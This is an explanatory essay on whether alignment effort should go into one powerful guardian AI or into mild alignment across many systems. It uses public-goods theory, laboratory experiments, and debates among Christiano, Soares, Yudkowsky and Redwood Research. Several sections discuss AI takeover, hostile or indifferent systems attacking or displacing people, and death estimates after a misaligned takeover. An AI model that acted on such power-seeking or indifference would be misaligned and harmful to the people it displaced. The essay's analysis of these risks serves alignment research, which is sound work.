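# One Guardian AI or Mild Alignment in Every AI System: Where Alignment Effort Should Go

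## The choice between one guardian and mild alignment everywhere

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want and not harm them. Most of it studies one system at a time. If many AI systems come to hold more power than people do, there is also the question of how to divide limited money, time and skilled people between two approaches. Researchers could try to make one powerful system care about people so firmly that it defends them against all the others, or they could try to make every system care at least a little, enough to refrain from harming people.

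Suppose a hundred AI systems together run most of the world's industry, research and defence. In one world, a single system would give up a great deal to protect people, while the other ninety-nine are indifferent and would hurt people whenever that was slightly more convenient. In the other, all hundred care slightly about people, and each would accept a small loss, but not a large one, to spare a town. Which world is safer for people?

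Whether one guardian AI or a hundred mildly aligned systems would be better for people depends on the threat. Against a disease that human laboratories cannot cure, the guardian may be worth more, because a cure has to be found only once. Against river pollution, the hundred mildly aligned systems look better. If only the guardian is aligned, the other ninety-nine systems will poison rivers wherever clean production costs a little extra. The guardian may be unable to stop them, but if it can, the comparison changes again.

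### Terms for the two routes

An *AI system* is an AI that makes its own decisions, and saying that it "cares" describes its conduct. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, a game-theoretic study of bargaining between people and AI, Mohseni (2026) infers preferences from what systems reliably do and makes no claim about their inner states. Mohseni represents the degree of care as a number between 0 and 1, the weight a system gives human welfare relative to its own goal. At 0, a system leaves resources to people only in exchange for something it needs from them.

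*Mild alignment* is a weak preference for human welfare that decides what a system does only when acting on it barely sets back the system's other goals. A mildly aligned system choosing between two factory sites of nearly equal value picks the one where nobody lives, but if that site is much more expensive, it builds on the inhabited one. *Robust alignment* is care for human welfare strong enough to govern what a system does under pressure, in new situations, and when acting on it seriously sets back the system's other goals. A large weight on human welfare does not guarantee robust alignment, since a system might care a great deal in every setting its developers tried and stop caring in one they never thought of.

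A *guardian* is one AI system, robustly aligned and stronger than the rest, that protects people from the others. The devoted system among the hundred has the care a guardian needs, but it is a guardian only if it is also stronger than the others.

A world is *unipolar* when one AI system, or its controller, holds decisive power, and *multipolar* when several do. The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a range between the two. At one end, a single system under one global authority keeps order by surveillance and enforcement. At the other, a network of AI agents, people and hybrid groups cooperates under shared protocols and norms. A world where a few governments each have a national AI project would fall somewhere between. A guardian that can overrule every other system makes its world unipolar, even if a hundred other systems operate there.

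Copies of one model count as separate systems because each acts on its own, but they are likely to fail together. *Correlated failure* means several systems going wrong at once because they share a model, a training method or a flaw, much as one bad batch of brake pads can disable a whole fleet of lorries. A hundred mildly aligned systems may therefore provide far fewer than a hundred separate chances of good conduct. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined how papers in AI safety and AI ethics engage with each other's concerns, and found only six that connected the fields on whether safe individual systems add up to a safe collection.

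*Lock-in* is an arrangement of power or values that nobody can change any longer. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay proposing a peacekeeping artificial superintelligence (ASI), contains an example in which England signs a treaty in 1700 giving up all of Canada in exchange for the whole galaxy outside the Earth. Nobody today would think the treaty binding, since its signatories could not speak for later generations and had no idea what they were trading away. Under lock-in, such a treaty would hold anyway, and nobody could undo it.

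### Human welfare as a public good

A *public good* benefits everyone who values it, whether or not they helped to pay for it. National defence is the standard example, because an army protects people who evade taxes as well as those who pay them. People are therefore tempted to *free-ride*, which means leaving others to pay for a good that they also value.

Human welfare has this character among AI systems that care about people. If one system feeds a city, every other system that wanted the city fed gets what it wanted without contributing, so, as Mohseni points out, each would rather another did the work. This is true even if the systems gain nothing for themselves from a thriving city. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies how the arrival of advanced AI could go, uses the term "moral public good" for something that many parties value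 on moral grounds and none values enough to fund alone. Its examples concern people, such as donors who each want less poverty in distant countries, but the same structure applies to AI systems. An indifferent system does not free-ride on the care of others, because it places no value on human welfare.

Public goods differ in how separate contributions combine, a distinction economists take from Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). An apartment building has all the kinds of public good that matter here.

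A *best-shot good* is a public good whose level depends on the largest single contribution. When a building catches fire, one tenant's prompt call to the fire brigade protects everybody, and more calls add nothing. Asteroid defence is also a best-shot good. The Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) explains that one successful interception protects every country.

A *weakest-link good* is a public good whose level depends on the smallest single contribution. For example, the street door of an apartment building keeps burglars out only as well as the most careless tenant locks it. Smallpox eradication was also a weakest-link good, according to Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, because it needed the active cooperation of every country. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977. If health workers had failed to isolate that patient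 and vaccinate the people around him, the disease could still be circulating.

A *summation good* is a public good whose level is the sum of all contributions. A tenants' fund for a new roof grows by whatever each household puts in, no matter who gives which part. Greenhouse gases add up in the same way, because the climate responds to the world's total emissions.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three cases with the defence of a walled city. If the wall's strength depends on the combined labour of its builders, safety is a summation good. If the wall varies in height and attackers climb over at the lowest point, safety is a weakest-link good. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety is a best-shot good.

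### The argument in its simplest form

Suppose that a number measures how much each of the hundred systems contributes to human welfare, and that alignment effort raises this number one point at a time. A budget of 100 points could go entirely to one system, or a single point could go to each. Write the contributions as *a*₁ to *a*₁₀₀. What people end up with depends on which rule their welfare follows:

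| Rule | Human welfare equals | One system at 100, the rest at 0 | All hundred at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | the largest of *a*₁ … *a*₁₀₀ | 100 | 1 |
| Weakest-link | the smallest of *a*₁ … *a*₁₀₀ | 0 | 1 |
| Summation | *a*₁ + … + *a*₁₀₀ | 100 | 100 |

If human welfare is a best-shot good, it depends only on the best-aligned system, so all alignment effort should go into one system. If it is a weakest-link good, it depends only on the worst-aligned system, so effort should go into all of them. If it is a summation good, it depends on total alignment, so the division among systems does not matter and effort should go wherever alignment takes the least effort to produce.

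The weakest-link row also shows how much effort the second route takes. Raising the best system from 100 to 101 takes one point, while raising the minimum across all systems from 1 to 2 takes a hundred, one for each system. If many of the systems are copies of the same model, one improvement in training may reach all the copies, but any hidden defect in that improvement would spread just as widely.

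The table is only a starting point for deciding where to put alignment effort. It assumes that a point of care always produces a point of welfare, which favors mild alignment. By definition, a mildly aligned system stops helping when that would require a large sacrifice. In an emergency that demands such a sacrifice, a hundred systems with one point of care each may contribute nothing, which would break the tie in the last row.

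A deeper problem is treating human welfare as one good with one rule. Varian notes that many real systems mix the cases, and human welfare surely does. Finding a cure takes one able and willing system, but safety from an engineered plague requires every system that could make one to refrain. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, used a classification by the economist Scott Barrett to divide up a related good in a world where governments build the first superintelligence. It classed the technical work of making that machine safe as a "single best effort" good, like asteroid defence. It classed keeping any one country from seizing the benefits as "mutual restraint", which exists only as long as countries hold back. The contributors in that analysis are states, not AI systems, but it shows how one large aim can have parts that need different kinds of effort.

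A guardian can also turn safety from attack from a weakest-link good into a best-shot good. One hostile system is enough to do the damage unless a guardian can detect and stop the attack, in which case people are as safe as the guardian makes them. In Varian's city, the guardian is a second, higher wall behind the one with the gap. This works only if the guardian is stronger than the attackers and still on the side of people, and it gives one system a degree of power that people may be unable to take back. Whether human welfare is a best-shot or a weakest-link good therefore depends partly on what people decide to build.

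### Two neighbouring questions

People often confuse this choice with the question of whether AI will care about human beings at all. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a thousand AIs with a thousand slightly different strange goals would help no one. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that if developers knew how to make one AI in ten good, people might hope for a tenth of the universe through a bargain struck by the good ones, but they think nobody is close to that level of skill. If they are right, neither a guardian nor mild alignment everywhere is achievable. The choice between the two matters only if alignment effort can produce some care for humans, because it is a choice about where to put that care.

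The opposite doubt is whether people need AI to care. Mohseni divides opinion into three views: that people will stay needed, that AI will stay under human direction or law however capable it becomes, and, as Mohseni believes, that the outcome depends on whether AI cares. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that incentives can restrain an uncaring AI. The AI in Thompson's model gives human welfare no weight, but where people can escape to a rival system, it limits what it takes from them because driving them away would reduce its future income. The worst outcome occurs only if people cannot credibly threaten punishment, have nowhere to flee, and face a short-sighted AI. The restraint in Thompson's model is not mild alignment, because it lasts only while the AI benefits from sparing people. A mildly aligned system would accept a small loss to spare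 them even if it gained nothing.

How many powerful AI systems are likely to emerge is a separate question again, and a matter of forecasting. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call it the polarity problem and model it as a race. A first system tries to disable a second before the second has a defence ready. One system ends up alone if its attack takes less time than the other's late start and preparation of a defence put together:

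attack time < lag time + defence time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustrative probabilities put the chance of a unipolar outcome at 92 per cent or more if the lag is months and attack and defence each take days. This figure doesn't measure whether the surviving system cares about people, since a world with one ruthless survivor is as unipolar as a world under a guardian. The two authors treat likelihood and safety separately, and tell readers who think a unipolar world is safer to reverse their recommendations. The forecast still affects the value of each route, because a guardian that arrives after a stronger rival would be of little use.

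### Who has taken sides

Most proposals for a policing AI come from people worried about the period when the first superintelligence appears. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* recommends a superhuman system with a narrow mandate to keep world peace, and mentions that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple were thinking about a very similar idea in 2022. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* extends the idea to space, with a guardian aboard each craft that leaves the solar system.

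Other writers would rather have many systems check one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge a multipolar world safer. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records optimists' hope that rival AIs will keep each other from dominating humanity. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study how several competing AIs might serve a person well even if none is fully aligned with that person. These writers rely on rivalry or diversity, which differs from mild alignment in every system, although the two could work together.

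Others hold that each system matters. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) warns that a single system with an incentive to seize power could destabilise a world with several systems. Mohseni, arguing against a suggestion by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, concludes that one well-aligned AI is not enough and calls for sufficient alignment in every system with substantial resources, which may be much more than mild alignment. A similar choice already arises on a small scale in today's software. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents on building a program to spot sepsis. Telling every agent to look after safety did not reliably close the gap with a single agent working alone, but naming one safety lead and giving the team a written safety document did.

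## Sorting human welfare by whether the best or the worst AI system decides it

The proposals for a single peacekeeping AI and Mohseni's call for enough alignment in every powerful system may be right about different parts of human welfare, even though they seem to conflict. Anyone dividing alignment effort therefore needs to know whether the best or the worst AI system decides each part.

### The rules as formulas

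If *n* parties contribute *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and everybody gets the amount *X*, the summation rule is *X* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ, the weakest-link rule is *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), and the best-shot rule is *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).

Before Hirshleifer's 1983 paper, economists mostly assumed summation, meaning that individual contributions add up to the total supply of a public good. Hirshleifer's main example of the weakest-link rule is an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia. Brooks retells it in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. Each islander builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea floods the whole island over the lowest one, so building higher than one's neighbour wastes money. For the best-shot rule, Hirshleifer had in mind a single prize of overwhelming importance that any one person's effort might win for the whole community.

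Many real cases fall between these formulas. In 1985 Hirshleifer published a correction that repaired a wrongly drawn diagram, left the argument standing, and added a formula for goods between summation and weakest-link. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

*X* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

This is the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if *w*₁ is 1 and the rest are 0. Weights that shrink gradually describe a good in which the worst contributor matters most but the others still count, such as flood protection on an island that has pumps as well as dykes. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) uses a different formula that also covers the cases between summation and best-shot.

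Varian restates the rules for the reliability of a computer system that several people maintain. The quantity of interest becomes *P*(*F*), the probability that the system works, where *F* is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of their efforts. In the example of the walled city, *P*(*F*) is the chance that the defence succeeds. Each person *i* gains *v*ᵢ if the system works, pays *c*ᵢ for each unit of effort, and chooses the effort that makes this as large as possible:

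*P*(*F*)*v*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

Under summation and best-shot, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, *v*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ, does all the work and everybody else free-rides. Under weakest-link, the person with the lowest ratio sets the level of effort for everyone.

These outcomes can be far apart. Suppose that the chance of success is *P*(*F*) = 1 − e^(−*F*), so that each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. Someone working alone stops when more effort is no longer worth its cost, and the chance of success is then 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of a unit of effort and *v* is the value they place on success. Suppose also that a devoted AI system values success at 100, a mildly aligned one values it at 2, and effort costs each of them 1 per unit. Under summation or best-shot, the devoted system does all the work and success is 99 per cent likely. Under weakest-link, the mildly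 aligned system stops at 50 per cent, and the devoted one stops there too because working harder would change nothing. If an indifferent system replaces the mildly aligned one, the chance under weakest-link falls to zero.

### A test with two questions

We can sort most parts of welfare by asking what would change, with everything else fixed, if one AI system became perfect, meaning as caring and as capable as a system could be, and what would change if one became hostile. Suppose a hundred systems each contribute 1 point, a perfect system would contribute 100, and a hostile one would do 100 points of damage.

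| Rule | All hundred at 1 | One becomes perfect | One becomes hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Weakest-link | 1 | 1 | −100 |
| Summation | 100 | 199 | −1 |

If a perfect system would bring a large gain and a hostile one would cause no loss, the good is probably best-shot. If the perfect system would bring no gain and the hostile one would cause a large loss, it is probably weakest-link. If the gain and the loss would be similar in size, the good is a sum. Sometimes a perfect system could secure the good on its own and a hostile one could destroy it on its own, so the outcome for people depends on which would win.

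When AI systems are copies of one model and likely to fail together, both questions should be asked about the model rather than each copy. Even a best-shot good can go unprovided if every system able to provide it runs on the same flawed model.

### Not being attacked

When nobody defends people, safety from attack follows the weakest-link pattern. Making one system in a hundred perfect leaves ninety-nine that might attack, and the danger grows with the number of systems. If each of the hundred has an independent 1 per cent chance of turning hostile over some period, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Varian also finds that risk tends to grow with numbers, because a larger group is likely to contain someone with less reason to make an effort. If the hundred systems are copies that can only go wrong together, the chance is 1 per cent, but all hundred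 would then turn hostile, leaving none to help.

Attackers have an advantage because their side is best-shot, meaning it is as strong as its strongest member. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models such a group attacking a group that is only as strong as its weakest member. When all players value victory equally, the stable outcome that no subgroup would want to abandon has one active attacker, and the other attackers free-ride. Hostile AI systems would therefore not need to conspire or be numerous to mount an attack.

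People can sometimes escape the weakest-link rule by their own efforts. Brooks points out that a cautious islander on Anarchia can build a dyke around all of their land, including the side that faces the neighbour. If two owners split a square island in half, the cautious one needs three side-lengths of dyke instead of two, but no longer depends on the other. The neighbour can use the dividing dyke and needs only two more, so together they build five side-lengths where a joint dyke would take four. Sealed air supplies and water systems without outside connections would be comparable protections against AI systems. They cost more than shared safety and protect only the people who have them, but they do not depend on how the worst system behaves.

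### Being defended

Once a hostile system is attacking, perfectly aligning another system can help a great deal. How much the remaining systems matter depends on whether defenders can pool their strength. Designing a vaccine against a new pathogen is close to best-shot, where the strongest effort decides the outcome. Searching a coastline for drones is closer to summation, because every extra patrol covers more of the coast.

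Suppose an attacker of strength 50 faces ninety-nine systems of strength 1. If the defenders' strengths add up, they total 99 and people are safe. If only the strongest defender counts, the defence has strength 1, and people need a single system stronger than 50. Even if strengths add up, a mildly aligned system may contribute only part of its strength. If each contributes a third, the total is 33 and the attacker wins.

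Defence can also be a weakest-link good. One example that Brooks collects from other economists is a military front, which the enemy breaks at its thinnest point. If separate AI systems guard the power grid, the water supply and the hospitals, and any one of them is indifferent, the others cannot close the gap it leaves.

### When a defender changes the rule

An effective defender, like a second and higher wall behind the one with the gap, turns protection from attack into a best-shot good. People are then safe if every system holds back or if

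strength of the best defender > strength of the strongest attacker

A defender can meet this condition only if the contest between attack and defence favours it in several ways.

The defender must not have too many places to guard. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to break only one. When the fronts are numerous, the defender's payoff is zero even if it has the advantage at each front, and it sometimes surrenders without a fight. In a laboratory version, Kovenock, in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, found that attackers concentrated on a single random target more than 80 per cent of the time when the larger force always won. When a larger force only improved the odds, they did so almost 45 per cent of the time, although theory predicted that they would spread their forces evenly. A guardian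 that protects every city and reservoir separately would face this problem, but if it could find and disable the hostile system before the attack began, it would have only one front to win.

The defender's cost of effort must also be low relative to the value of what it protects. In Varian's model, the probability that the system survives depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. The defender has a cost of *c* per unit of effort and gains *v* if the system survives, while the attacker has a cost of *d* and gains *w* if it fails. If *c*/*v* is smaller than *d*/*w*, the attacker makes no effort and the defender makes just enough to deter it. If *c*/*v* is larger, the defender has to work at full capacity and the attacker keeps attacking. A defender that cares more about people has a higher *v*, so two AI systems with the same weapons and costs could fall on opposite sides of this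 comparison if one is robustly aligned and the other only mildly.

Varian's result is more reliable for small attacks than for large ones. On the curve used earlier, a defender with *c* = 1 and *v* = 100 stops at about 4.6 units of effort, which leaves a 1 per cent chance of failure. An attacker with *d* = 1 and *w* = 10 can expect 0.1 if it does nothing. Attacking with 1 unit raises the expected gain to only 0.27, which is less than the attack costs. Attacking with 4 units raises it to about 5.5, which is more than the cost of 4. Each unit of attack does more damage than the one before, so a defence that deters every small attack can still leave a large one worthwhile, and a defender has to prepare for the largest attack that anyone could mount.

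Speed matters too, because a defender that detects a plague only after it has spread can limit the deaths but not prevent them. Whether any guardian could meet all these conditions depends on its strength and on who controls it. If a guardian does meet them, the second question of the test becomes most serious for the guardian itself, because no stronger system would exist to stop it if it turned hostile.

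### Food, room and energy

Once people are safe from attack, supplying them with food, living space and energy comes close to being a best-shot good. One system with enough land, machines and power could provide for everyone, even if ninety-nine others were indifferent. If people were not already safe, a hostile system could burn the crops, and the food supply would be as fragile as safety from attack.

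When no AI system has enough resources to supply everyone, how well people are supplied depends more on the sum of what all systems contribute. If the most caring system controls 1% of the world's farmland, it can feed some people very well, but the rest depend on what other systems provide.

Free-riding is a larger worry here than hostility. In Varian's model, the provider stops when further effort is no longer worthwhile to it, ignoring the value of the result to the others. If a hundred mildly aligned systems each value success at 2 and effort costs 1 per unit, then on the same curve as before, one system works until success is 50 per cent likely and the rest do nothing. If they acted together and counted the value to all of them, they would continue until it was 99.5 per cent likely. Varian also notes that the "wrong" party can end up doing the work, because the system that cares most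 relative to its costs may be an inefficient provider, while one that could do the work at lower cost free-rides. People would still get their food, but the system providing it would give up more than necessary, which is a reason to want that system's care to be strong.

### Many small encroachments

AI systems could also harm people without attacking them, by gradually using up what people need. Suppose a hundred systems each take half a per cent of a region's fresh water to cool their machines, so that together they take half of it. If one system becomes perfectly aligned and takes nothing, the total falls to 49.5 per cent. If one becomes less aligned and takes 5 per cent, the total rises to 54.5 per cent. Neither change decides the outcome, so this part of welfare depends on the sum of what all the systems do.

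Alignment effort does the most good here where it produces the most restraint per unit of effort. That will often be in the systems with the largest demand for land, water or power, since a system that runs a tenth of industry matters more than dozens of small ones. Mild alignment is also more useful here than against attack, because a system may give up very little with each act of restraint. A guardian whose task is to stop attacks might not intervene at all.

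The harm may not grow as smoothly as the total. A river can lose water for years with little effect and then run dry in one summer. Such goods have a threshold, and the systems may lack information about where it is.

### How people behave under each rule

Economists have tested the rules on volunteers playing for small sums of money. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, compared all three. In theory, free-riding should be rarest under weakest-link, where a player who holds back lowers everyone's return, including their own, and most common under best-shot, where a second contribution adds nothing. The results strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn. When players chose at the same time, they report only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

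David Levine's book *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* gives the payoffs of their best-shot game. Two players could each contribute nothing, $1.64, $3.28, $4.10 or $6.50, and the larger contribution determined what both received:

| Larger contribution | Paid to each player | Left for a player who contributes alone |
|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| $1.64 | $1.95 | $0.31 |
| $3.28 | $3.70 | $0.42 |
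| $4.10 | $4.50 | $0.40 |
| $6.50 | $6.60 | $0.10 |

A player who has to pay alone does best by contributing $3.28, which leaves them 42 cents. The other player receives $3.70 without contributing. A player who moves first should therefore contribute nothing and leave the second player to pay, and this is more or less what happened.

Knowing the other player's payoffs changes how people play. Levine describes a 1992 variation by Prasnikar and Roth in which each player kept the same position for all ten games. When players knew that both faced the same payoffs, the player who moved first contributed nothing in the last eight rounds. When they knew only their own payoffs, one player usually still paid $3.28 and the other nothing, but in more than half of those games the first player paid, since someone who pays immediately never learns that the other player would have paid.

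Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, measured how much the rule itself matters. They divided 126 students among three two-player games with the same payoff table: a summation game with simultaneous choices, a summation game in which one player moved first, and a best-shot game in which one player moved first. In each game, selfish players should end up with one person paying for everything and the other for nothing. Over the last five of fourteen rounds, this happened in 61 per cent of best-shot games, 17 per cent of summation games played in turn, and 1 per cent of summation games with simultaneous choices.

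Andreoni and colleagues explain the difference by the alternatives that players had. Under summation, a player who felt exploited could hope for a more equal outcome that also paid more. Under best-shot, a second contribution was wasted, so sharing the cost had no such benefit. The total contribution in the summation games and the largest contribution in the best-shot game were both about 7 units. Free-riding in the best-shot game mainly changed who paid. For people who depend on AI systems, that matters only if it makes the contributing system less likely to keep contributing.

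The weakest-link rule discourages free-riding, but players can get stuck at low contributions. Cornes and Hartley show that any equal level of contribution is stable, from zero up to the amount the least willing player wants. If everyone expects the others to contribute nothing, nobody gains by contributing alone. Hirshleifer thought players would settle on the best of these levels, but Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported this.

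Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, tested how the difficulty grows when nobody knows how much is enough. In Vienna, 580 students played in groups of ten. Each had 20 tokens, and every member of a group lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to contribute at least 15 tokens, worth €3.50. Under the summation rule, the group needed 150 tokens in total, no matter who gave them. In other groups, the computer drew the threshold at random from a narrow or wide range after the students had decided. Before the decisive round, the students exchanged unenforceable promises.

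| Average chance of reaching the threshold | Known threshold | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 90% | 46% | 15% |
| Summation | 60% | 74% | 50% |

When the threshold was known, the weakest-link groups did better than the summation groups, which agrees with Harrison and Hirshleifer. When it was uncertain, the weakest-link groups mostly failed, even though the average contribution barely changed. In the wide-range groups, 5 per cent of the students gave nothing and 17 per cent gave fewer than 15 tokens, and under the weakest-link rule the others could not make up for them. The differences within the summation row are not statistically significant. They also conflict with earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in which a wide range cut success under summation from 80 per cent to 7 per cent. Each figure comes from about ten groups, and the fall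 in success under weakest-link is more dependable than the differences under summation.

When the threshold was known, promises raised the success rate from 30 to 90 per cent under the weakest-link rule and from 30 to 60 per cent under the summation rule. When the threshold could fall anywhere in a wide range, they raised the weakest-link rate only from 2 to 15 per cent.

### From student volunteers to AI systems

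In all these games, the experimenters chose the rule and then observed how people responded to it. The results are therefore evidence about incentives under a known rule. They can't show which rule governs a given part of human welfare, because that depends on facts about weapons, farmland and water.

The volunteers also earned money from the public good, so a student who ruined a weakest-link group lost €15 along with everyone else. A mildly aligned AI system is in a somewhat similar position, because it counts harm to people as a small loss. An indifferent system loses nothing by not contributing, and a hostile one gains. The finding that people rarely free-ride under the weakest-link rule therefore gives no reason to expect systems that do not care about people to contribute.

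Group size is another obstacle. If each AI system independently had a 5 per cent chance of contributing nothing, matching the share of students who did so in the wide-range weakest-link groups, a group of ten would have no such member about 60 per cent of the time, and a group of a hundred less than 1 per cent of the time. Copies of one model would not be independent, however. They might predict each other's choices far better than strangers in Vienna could, which would make it easier to settle on a high contribution, but a shared flaw might also lead all of them to contribute nothing.

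The students also had equal resources and little at stake, and they largely kept their promises. AI systems could exchange promises faster and in more detail, but the benefit depends on whether they keep them when they could gain by breaking them, and experiments on students cannot show that.

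## How much care is enough when many systems share the job

Suppose that protecting people takes 4 units of resources, and that a system's care for them is the most it would give up to see them protected. Three AI systems value protection at 5, 3 and 1. The first provides all 4 units and is still better off by 1, while the other two benefit without contributing. If the values are 3, 3 and 1 instead, protection is worth less than 4 units to each system, so none provides it alone. People go unprotected, even though protection is worth 7 units to the three systems together.

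A single system that valued protection at 7 would give up the 4 units and be better off by 3. So an amount of care that is enough in one system can fail when it is divided among several, and adding more systems does not necessarily help. A hundred systems that each value protection at 1 have far more total care than the group with values of 5, 3 and 1, but none of them would give up 4 units alone.

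The systems could get around this by each contributing part of what protection requires. If the two that value protection at 3 contribute 2 each, both are better off by 1, and neither gains by withdrawing, because the protection would then stop. But if neither expects the other to contribute, neither gains by contributing first, so doing nothing is also stable. Players of weakest-link games get stuck at low contributions in a similar way. In the group of a hundred, any five systems could contribute 0.8 each, but every system would prefer to benefit without contributing.

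It would also help if protecting people took fewer resources. If a system had to give up 0.9 instead of 4, every one of these systems would be willing to protect people alone, including those that value it at only 1. Mild alignment might therefore be enough if protection takes few resources, and several writers think a superintelligence could spare people by giving up almost nothing.

### What sparing people would cost

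Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. The AI would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy by leaving a gap that lets sunlight reach the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, and expects the AI to refuse, as Arnault would.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that keeping people alive would mainly delay an AI that was covering the Earth with industry. The delay would probably be less than a month, and the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, but probably still less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth.

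An indifferent system would not make even these sacrifices. People's survival therefore depends on whether AI systems would care about them at all, and whether people could live with that kind of care.

### Christiano and Soares on tiny amounts of care

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, debated this with Soares in an online discussion of one of Soares's essays. Christiano asked whether an AI would respect the preferences of whatever weak creatures exist, and measured this by the share of its resources it would use to help them get what they want. Soares called this respect "pseudokindness" because "kindness" suggests too much.

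Christiano's main evidence is how humans treat weaker creatures. People kill cows when it serves another purpose, but they also care a little about what cows want, and Christiano thinks humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on protecting the preferences of weaker creatures. Because humans are the only smart minds anyone has observed, Christiano finds it strange to be confident, as Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to be, that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

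Christiano also argues that a mind with many varied preferences has many chances for one to be kind, and that a tiny kind preference is so small a disadvantage that training would hardly ever remove it. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for appearing kind. But Christiano grants that a system will eventually stop being kind if training continues as it becomes very capable and kindness is often a serious disadvantage in that training.

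Soares agreed that people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way, but thought most ways of satisfying them would go badly. An AI that granted wishes might leave only the most careful people alive and well. An AI could go by what people say they want, what their behaviour reveals, or what they would want after long reflection, and these can be very different. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

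Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. Soares might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship. Even a sincere preference can get no resources if there is a slightly better use for them.

Christiano answered that a helper does not need a theory of anyone's true preferences to avoid doing something as bad as murder. If the creatures clearly dislike the help, the helper can try something else, and respecting others usually includes letting them run their own lives. He accepted that an AI spending a trillionth of its resources on people might only store their minds and run them later, but he thought that at a billionth, people would not have to die.

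The debate led Soares to think there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that an AI with more or less random goals would keep the existing people around and change them to suit itself, but Soares remained much more sceptical that it would treat them well.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares people with horses, which lost their economic use but survive because some people enjoy having them. An AI that enjoyed having people around in the same way would not kill them, but Soares thinks building such an AI is a large alignment problem that nobody knows how to solve.

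Yudkowsky and Soares take this further in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to their book. They point out that an AI that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice. An AI that wanted to preserve people might edit them first, as people preserving nature might edit out its parasites. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for ever, or value all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous kind. They offer these cases as illustrations, not predictions.

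The objection that care can go wrong in many ways is stronger against a good future than against bare survival. An AI can leave people alone with their planet and its sunlight without deciding much about what they want, but it would have to make many such decisions to give them a flourishing civilisation. The two sides disagree mainly about the care an AI would pick up by accident. Someone dividing alignment effort plans to produce care on purpose, and can use Christiano's figures to estimate how little might be enough if the effort succeeds.

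### Why people could die despite some care

Christiano nevertheless gives an AI takeover about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people, and he does not think most of the danger comes from indifferent AIs. People might die in the fighting during a takeover, or because an AI wants to harm them. Protecting people might take more resources than expected, or an AI might be in such a hurry that even a short delay matters. Several AIs might also each care a little but fail to coordinate, as in the example with 3, 3 and 1, but on a much larger scale.

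Redwood Research describes how that failure could happen. Suppose several AIs are racing to expand their industries. If they all slow down for a month to keep people alive, each may lose little, because none falls behind the others. But if only one slows down, its rivals may take a substantial part of the resources it would have had.

Impatience can have a similar effect. If an AI values everything 1 per cent less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of what it hopes to gain by about 0.08 per cent, which is more than 800,000 times a billionth.

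Redwood Research estimates that after a takeover by misaligned AIs, there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a tiny motivation to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that such a motivation is not enough. Together these give about a 70 per cent chance that a tiny motivation exists and is enough. This estimate covers only deaths from industrial expansion, because an AI that benefited substantially from killing people during the takeover would need to care much more to hold back. After adding the other dangers, Redwood Research expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. These numbers are guesses about worlds in which alignment has largely failed, so they are a poor measure of what deliberate mild alignment would achieve.

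### Forethought's model of shared care

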